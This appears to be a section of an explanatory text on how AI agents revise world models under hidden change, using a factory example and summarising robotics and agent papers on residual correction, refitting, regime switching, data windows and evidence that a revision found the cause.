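An agent that infers the hidden state cannot detect a condition its model leaves out, such as the faulty feeder. If its predictions keep failing, it can revise the model by correcting the predictions, updating the parameters, or adding a variable or regime to the structure.

Suppose the factory's agent moves to the second plant, where Fast succeeds 48% of the time instead of 76%. It could subtract 28 percentage points from its prediction for Fast, re-estimate the rate from new runs, or add wear to the model and learn that only 40% of the machines are sound. Each revision gives the right average success rate, but only the model with wear lets the agent treat sound and worn machines differently.

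### Correcting the prediction

*Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (An, Jia and colleagues, 2026) corrects a robot's world model without changing its parameters. The robot's policy starts from a random sequence of actions and refines it in small steps. During the last of these steps, the world model predicts where the sequence would lead, and the method nudges the sequence towards outcomes like those in expert demonstrations.

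The model summarises each observation as a list of numbers, z. Let f(z_t, a) be its prediction of the next summary after action a. In its simplest form, the correction works as follows:

1. The inputs are the current summary z_t, a candidate action a and a stored correction c_t, which starts at zero.
2. The output is the corrected prediction f(z_t, a) + c_t.
3. After the robot acts, the method computes the residual r_t = z_{t+1} − f(z_t, a_t).
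4. It then updates the correction: c_{t+1} = (1 − g)c_t + g r_t.

The gain g is a number between 0 and 1, and c is an average of past residuals, weighted toward recent ones. If the residual settles at a constant value, c approaches that value and the corrected prediction becomes exact. An and colleagues prove this in different but equivalent notation. In their tests, though, the size of the residual fluctuated late in an episode, with a standard deviation of 11–21% of its average.

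The correction reduced prediction error by 73.3% on a simulated task called Square. On a real robot, the reduction was 65.4% for putting a peach in a box and 76.4% for opening a drawer. In all three tests, the robot's arm started in an unusual position. Other tests changed the lighting, background, object layout or sensor noise, but none changed hidden dynamics such as friction or mass.

Better predictions did not always produce better actions. On Square, the success rate was 40% with guidance from either the corrected or the uncorrected model. On two other simulated tasks, prediction error fell by only 36%, but success rose by 8 and 10 percentage points. The full method also gives more weight to the numbers that the robot's actions can influence. Compared with a policy without guidance, it raised success from 40% to 80% with the peach and from 20% to 70% with the drawer, based on 20 trials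 for each figure.

The same correction applies to every candidate action, which would be a problem in the factory. After the agent had run on Fast for a while at the second plant, c would approach −0.28. If the agent also applied this correction to Slow, it would predict 0.48 for Fast and 0.32 for Slow, so it would still choose Fast. It would need a separate correction for each setting. A shared correction is more useful to a robot that has to reach a particular place, because if every movement ends two centimetres too far left, the robot can aim two centimetres to the right of its target.

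### Updating the parameters

Updating the parameters can change how the prediction depends on the action. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does this while a robot carries out a task. After each short group of actions, the method adjusts the weights in the model's last layers to reduce its average prediction error on the five most recent transitions, using the same rule that Kajitsuka and colleagues used to adjust their estimate of an object's hidden property. The robot then plans its next actions with the updated model. Updating nearly doubled the robot's success rate at pushing blocks of unfamiliar shapes. Wang and colleagues also changed the dynamics of a simulated maze task by cutting the moving object's mass to a fifth or increasing damping twentyfold. The fixed model already did well there, perhaps because the last three frames gave it information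 about motion, and updating improved the results further. Each episode starts from the original model, so a bad update doesn't affect later episodes, but the robot has to relearn the same change each time.

Updates can also accumulate over a whole training run. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback*, train a robot's policy inside a learned video model and keep refitting that model to real experience. Four processes run at the same time:

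1. The real robot carries out the current policy and records each episode, including whether it succeeded.
2. The world model trains on all the real transitions so far. Each round of training adjusts a small set of added weights for 400 steps, followed by 100 steps that keep the model fast enough for simulation.
3. A search algorithm returns to decision points in real episodes and simulates alternative actions from there. A separate network judges whether each simulated attempt succeeds.
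4. The policy trains on comparisons between alternatives that start from the same point.

To measure the effect of refitting, Luo and colleagues repeated the training with the world model fixed.

| Task | Real trials per result | Success with a fixed model | Success with refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing blocks from a tower | 150 | 64.67% | 69.33% |
| Throwing a ball into a bucket | 90 | 26.67% | 40.00% |
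| Tabletop curling | 135 | 52.59% | 64.44% |

The difference for the tower could easily be chance, while the other two are about twice their standard error. Before this training, the policy succeeded 25.56% of the time at throwing and 51.11% at curling. Training in a fixed model therefore barely improved success on these tasks, and nearly all of the improvement came from refitting.

In one curling episode, the fixed model wrongly moved a stone that had already stopped, an error that could change the score of a simulated shot. Refitting reduced the average pixel error on 64 real curling episodes from 19.52 to 12.96, though the refitted model had trained on those episodes and the fixed one had not. Refitting helped because the policy kept reaching situations that the original data covered poorly, as in Kieto's battle game. The physics of the tasks stayed the same, and the experiment did not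 test a change in hidden state.

### Starting or recalling a model for a regime

A single model that is continually refit has to relearn old conditions whenever they return. Hidden-mode MDPs avoid this by giving each condition, or mode, its own model. According to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017), Choi and colleagues introduced them in 1999. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025), each mode e has its own transition probabilities p_e and rewards r_e, but all modes share the same states and actions. The agent cannot observe the mode, which changes according to a Markov chain q(e′ | e).

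*Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes* (2020) points out that every hidden-mode MDP has an equivalent POMDP whose hidden state includes the mode. The hidden-mode version is more restricted because it assumes that there are few modes and that the mode rarely changes. The original version also required the designer to fix the number of modes in advance, and the agent could not learn new ones during use.

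Later methods detect a change and keep what the agent learned before it. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) lists examples from 2006, 2019 and 2021. In outline, an agent of this kind works as follows:

1. It stores a model and a policy for each regime it has met, and uses one pair at a time.
2. After each action, it compares how well the stored models predicted the outcome and adds the result to a running score for each.
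3. If another stored model's score passes a threshold, the agent recalls that model and its policy.
4. If no stored model predicts well, the agent starts a new one and trains it on the data that follow.

Recalling a stored model saves a lot of data. Suppose the factory's agent has stored success rates of 0.76 and 0.48 for Fast. When the mix of machines changes from 80% sound to 40%, about 25 runs on Fast give odds of 100 to 1 in favour of 0.48. The agent can then use that accurate rate, whereas a new estimate from the same 25 runs would typically be off by 0.1. Returning to 0.76 after the mix recovers takes about 28 runs, and in both cases only runs on Fast provide the evidence.

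If 60% of the machines are sound, Fast succeeds 62% of the time and neither stored model fits. An agent could keep adding regimes, but a continuous hidden variable, like those in hidden-parameter MDPs, would describe the factory better.

A model can also gain a new condition instead of a whole regime. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, give a language-model agent a world model made of testable rules. Each rule has the form "if condition C holds and the agent does A, then Y follows". The language model itself never changes. The agent revises its rules in five steps:

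1. An outcome contradicts a prediction, or the agent does not know something that would affect its next decision.
2. The agent proposes one or more rules that could explain the situation.
3. It tests them against later events or runs an experiment, after fixing in advance which results would support or contradict each rule.
4. It relies on a rule only after enough support from separate episodes, objects and tests. The event that prompted the rule is never enough by itself.
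5. If counterexamples appear, the agent narrows the rule, suspends it or stops using it.

In one test of EvoBelief, the agent had to open a locked door with one of three keys. The blue key worked for the first 20 episodes and the green one for the next 20, and the agent was not told of the change. In the simplest version, EvoBelief succeeded in 83% of episodes before the switch and 78% after it, while the same agent without learned rules succeeded in about half in both periods. In two harder versions with additional hidden rules, EvoBelief's success rate rose from 62% before the switch to 95% after it in one, and from 78% to 82% in the other. The agent without learned rules almost never succeeded in either.

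These rules can refer only to things the agent can observe, such as the colour of a key. In the factory, a rule could link a bad part on Fast to a higher chance of another bad part, but it could not include wear unless someone measured it. The agent also replaced the rule about the blue key without learning what made the keys switch, so it could not predict the next switch.

### How much recent data to use

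An agent that refits its model has to decide how far back its data should go. Suppose it estimates Fast's success rate from the last n runs on Fast, each on a different machine, and knows that Slow succeeds 60% of the time. The share of sound machines then falls from 80% to 40%, which lowers Fast's success rate from 76% to 48%. After k more runs on Fast, the expected estimate is 0.76 − 0.28k/n, so it falls below 0.6 once k exceeds about 57% of n. Until the agent switches, each run on Fast produces on average 0.12 fewer good parts than a run on Slow would.

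| Window n | Typical error when nothing changes | False drops below 0.6 when nothing changes | Runs before the expected estimate falls below 0.6 | Good parts lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.096 | One in 135 runs | 12 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.043 | One in 44,000 runs | 58 | 7 |
| 500 | 0.019 | Practically none | 286 | 34 |

A short window follows the change quickly but also makes the agent abandon Fast by mistake. The best length depends on how often the mix changes. If the mix alternated every 200 runs and the agent kept using Fast, a window of 500 would give an estimate between 0.59 and 0.65, although the true rate would always be either 0.76 or 0.48.

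The gain in An and colleagues' method involves the same choice. A gain of 0.1 produces as much noise as a window of 19 runs. On four simulated tasks, gains between 0.015 and 0.375 reduced the prediction error by 8–25%, but a gain of 0.75 increased it by 9–20%.

Some methods avoid choosing a single window. *ε-WM* (2026) combines several predictors, each with one part that adapts quickly and another that adapts slowly. It uses prediction errors to update both parts and to shift weight towards the predictors that fit the new dynamics.

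Another option is to keep a long window until something changes, then discard the old data. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) tested this on a simulated walking robot. The method compares the model's prediction error with its recent average and adds up the excess. When the total passes a threshold, the method keeps only the latest 10,000 of about 150,000 stored transitions. The policy and the model keep their learned parameters and continue training on the newer data.

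Yang compared this with keeping all the data and with starting a new dynamics model. The table gives average returns over three runs for the first 30,000 frames after the change and for the next 60,000.

| Response to the change | Gravity doubled | Motors at half strength |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all data | 268, then 256 | 172, then 173 |
| Start a new dynamics model | 171, then 441 | 183, then 440 |
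| Discard old data | 323, then 459 | 278, then 467 |

Discarding the data worked best at first, because a new model has to relearn everything, but the two approaches ended up about level. In these comparisons, the method received the exact time of the change. When it had to detect doubled gravity itself, it took 200 to 1,000 frames, raised no false alarms in three runs, and recovered just as well.

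Discarding old data lowered returns when the change was smaller. With gravity only 50% stronger, an agent that kept all its data recovered to a return of about 900, while one that discarded old data levelled off at about 716. Much of the old data was still correct. The size of the alarm might help an agent decide how much to discard, but Yang did not test this.

### Forgetting what still holds

Refitting a model can also worsen its performance on other tasks. One way to prevent this is to freeze the model and learn a separate correction. *Sandwich-Residuals* (2026) describes an earlier method, ReDRAW, that learns such a correction from a small data set collected in the new conditions. The correction can vary with the situation, unlike a running average of residuals.

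*SpikeWorld* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a stored correction with refitting part of the model over six stages of changes to a robot's actuators. The stored correction reduced prediction error by 19.3%, used 28.8 kilobytes of memory, and left the model's other outputs for the same inputs unchanged. Refitting reduced the error by 21.9% but used 1.93 megabytes.

### Late, missing and unrequested feedback

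If the factory's inspectors report each part's quality 50 runs late, the agent makes 50 extra runs on Fast after the mix gets worse and loses 6 more good parts, whatever window it uses. Missing reports do more harm if the chance of a report going missing depends on the outcome. For example, if the agent receives reports on every good part but only half of the bad ones, Fast's recorded success rate at the second plant is 0.48/(0.48 + 0.26) = 0.65. If the agent compares this with Slow's rate of 0.6 from the original log, which is complete, it will never switch.

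Once the agent has switched to Slow, it also gets no feedback about Fast. Suppose its window of 20 runs contains only data from the worse mix when the share of sound machines returns to 80%. It then needs about nine new runs on Fast before the expected estimate rises above 0.6.

Trying Fast on 5% of runs leads to a delay of about 180 runs and a loss of 27 good parts. Trying it on 20% of runs reduces the delay to 45 runs and the loss to 6 parts. But while Slow is the better setting, the more frequent trials lose 24 good parts per 1,000 runs instead of 6. EvoBelief also needed deliberate trials. In the key experiments, an agent that could not run its own experiments did no better than one without learned rules.

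The refitting rule in *RSI-Anything* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) accounts for missing feedback. In the paper's code-repair task, a world model ranks four proposed fixes and the system runs only one, so it does not observe how the other three would have performed. The system classifies its model as reliable, unreliable or insufficiently tested, and it treats too little coverage as insufficient testing rather than evidence of reliability. It refits the model only if the model is unreliable and there are enough data and computing resources.

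Ranking fixes with the world model raised the repair rate from 26.3% to 29.2%, and refitting raised it to 31.2%.

### When the world changes mid-task

A robot that sees a change may still respond poorly to it. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 pretrained robot policies on 8,000 pairs of simulated episodes. Both episodes in a pair began with the same state and actions, but in one of them something then changed, such as the target's position, the camera angle or the amount of sensor noise.

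The changes reduced success by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points, depending on the policy. With the changes, each policy failed between 20.8% and 56.1% of the tasks it had completed without them. Moving the target caused the largest loss for 11 of the 14 policies. Policies that predict future states as well as actions did not do consistently better or worse than the others.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how many actions four of the policies took between observations. At every interval tested, success was 11.1 to 23.0 percentage points lower when the task changed. Observing more often could also lower success. For example, one policy completed 39.2% of the changed tasks when it observed every 16 actions, but 10.8% when it observed every two.

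In a separate camera experiment with three policies, 84 cases succeeded when the camera kept either the original view or the new view throughout, but failed when the view changed midway. The policy received a new observation after the change in all 84 cases, and in 13 of them it had no old actions left to finish. The failures therefore also depended on what the robot had already done, since a difficult view and outdated actions cannot fully explain them.

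The benchmark tested the policies as released, so it does not measure how much revising a model would help. The changes it introduced were also mostly visible, whereas a robot can detect a slippery floor only from its effects. Adding a step that repaired noisy images did recover part of the loss from sudden sensor noise, raising one policy's success on 300 cases from 40.7% to 47.7% without retraining.

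### Evidence that a revision found the cause

A model's prediction error can fall after a change because the model has been refitted to recent data. Lower error may also be weak evidence that the agent inferred the hidden state if knowing that state would barely improve the prediction. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (2026) gives the example of a hidden wind that keeps pushing an agent towards one wall. The agent's position soon reveals the wind's direction, so even a model without memory can predict the next step well. The paper recommends measuring how much knowing the hidden variable would improve predictions made from the model's existing inputs. If it would improve them very little, good predictions are no evidence that the agent inferred the variable.

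Evidence is stronger when a model of the cause and a recent average make different predictions. At the second plant, both predict that Fast will succeed 48% of the time overall, but their predictions differ once something is known about a particular machine.

| Next part on Fast | Recent average | Model with wear |
|---|---|---|
| After a good part from the same machine | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| After a bad part from the same machine | 0.48 | 0.25 |
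| After an inspector finds the machine sound | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| After a mechanic repairs the machine | 0.48 | 0.90 |

The first two rows do not show that a model represents wear, because a model whose only extra input is the last part's quality could also match them. That model would still predict 0.25 if the last part was bad and a mechanic then repaired the machine. A model that represents both wear and the effect of the repair would predict 0.9 without data from new parts. A library of regimes would also fail this test if it needed new outcomes to retrieve the right model.

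The agent should make such predictions before it sees the results. Wang and colleagues required this when they tested EvoBelief on Reactor Lab, a simulated science task. The agent had to discover how a property of a crystal determines the right reactor setting. It compared several possible laws, then used the one it had not ruled out to predict the result for a crystal it had not yet tried. It completed 83.3% of the standard tasks and 58.3% of the harder ones, while the other agents completed none.

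Completing a task is weaker evidence that an agent's model is correct than a correct prediction is, because an agent can succeed without knowing what caused the outcome. Another task, Plant Nutrients, has a hidden rule about which nutrients make a seed grow, and a separate score for knowledge of that rule. Two of the other agents each completed 75% of the 12 harder versions with a knowledge score of zero. EvoBelief completed 83.3%, but its knowledge score was only 33.3%.
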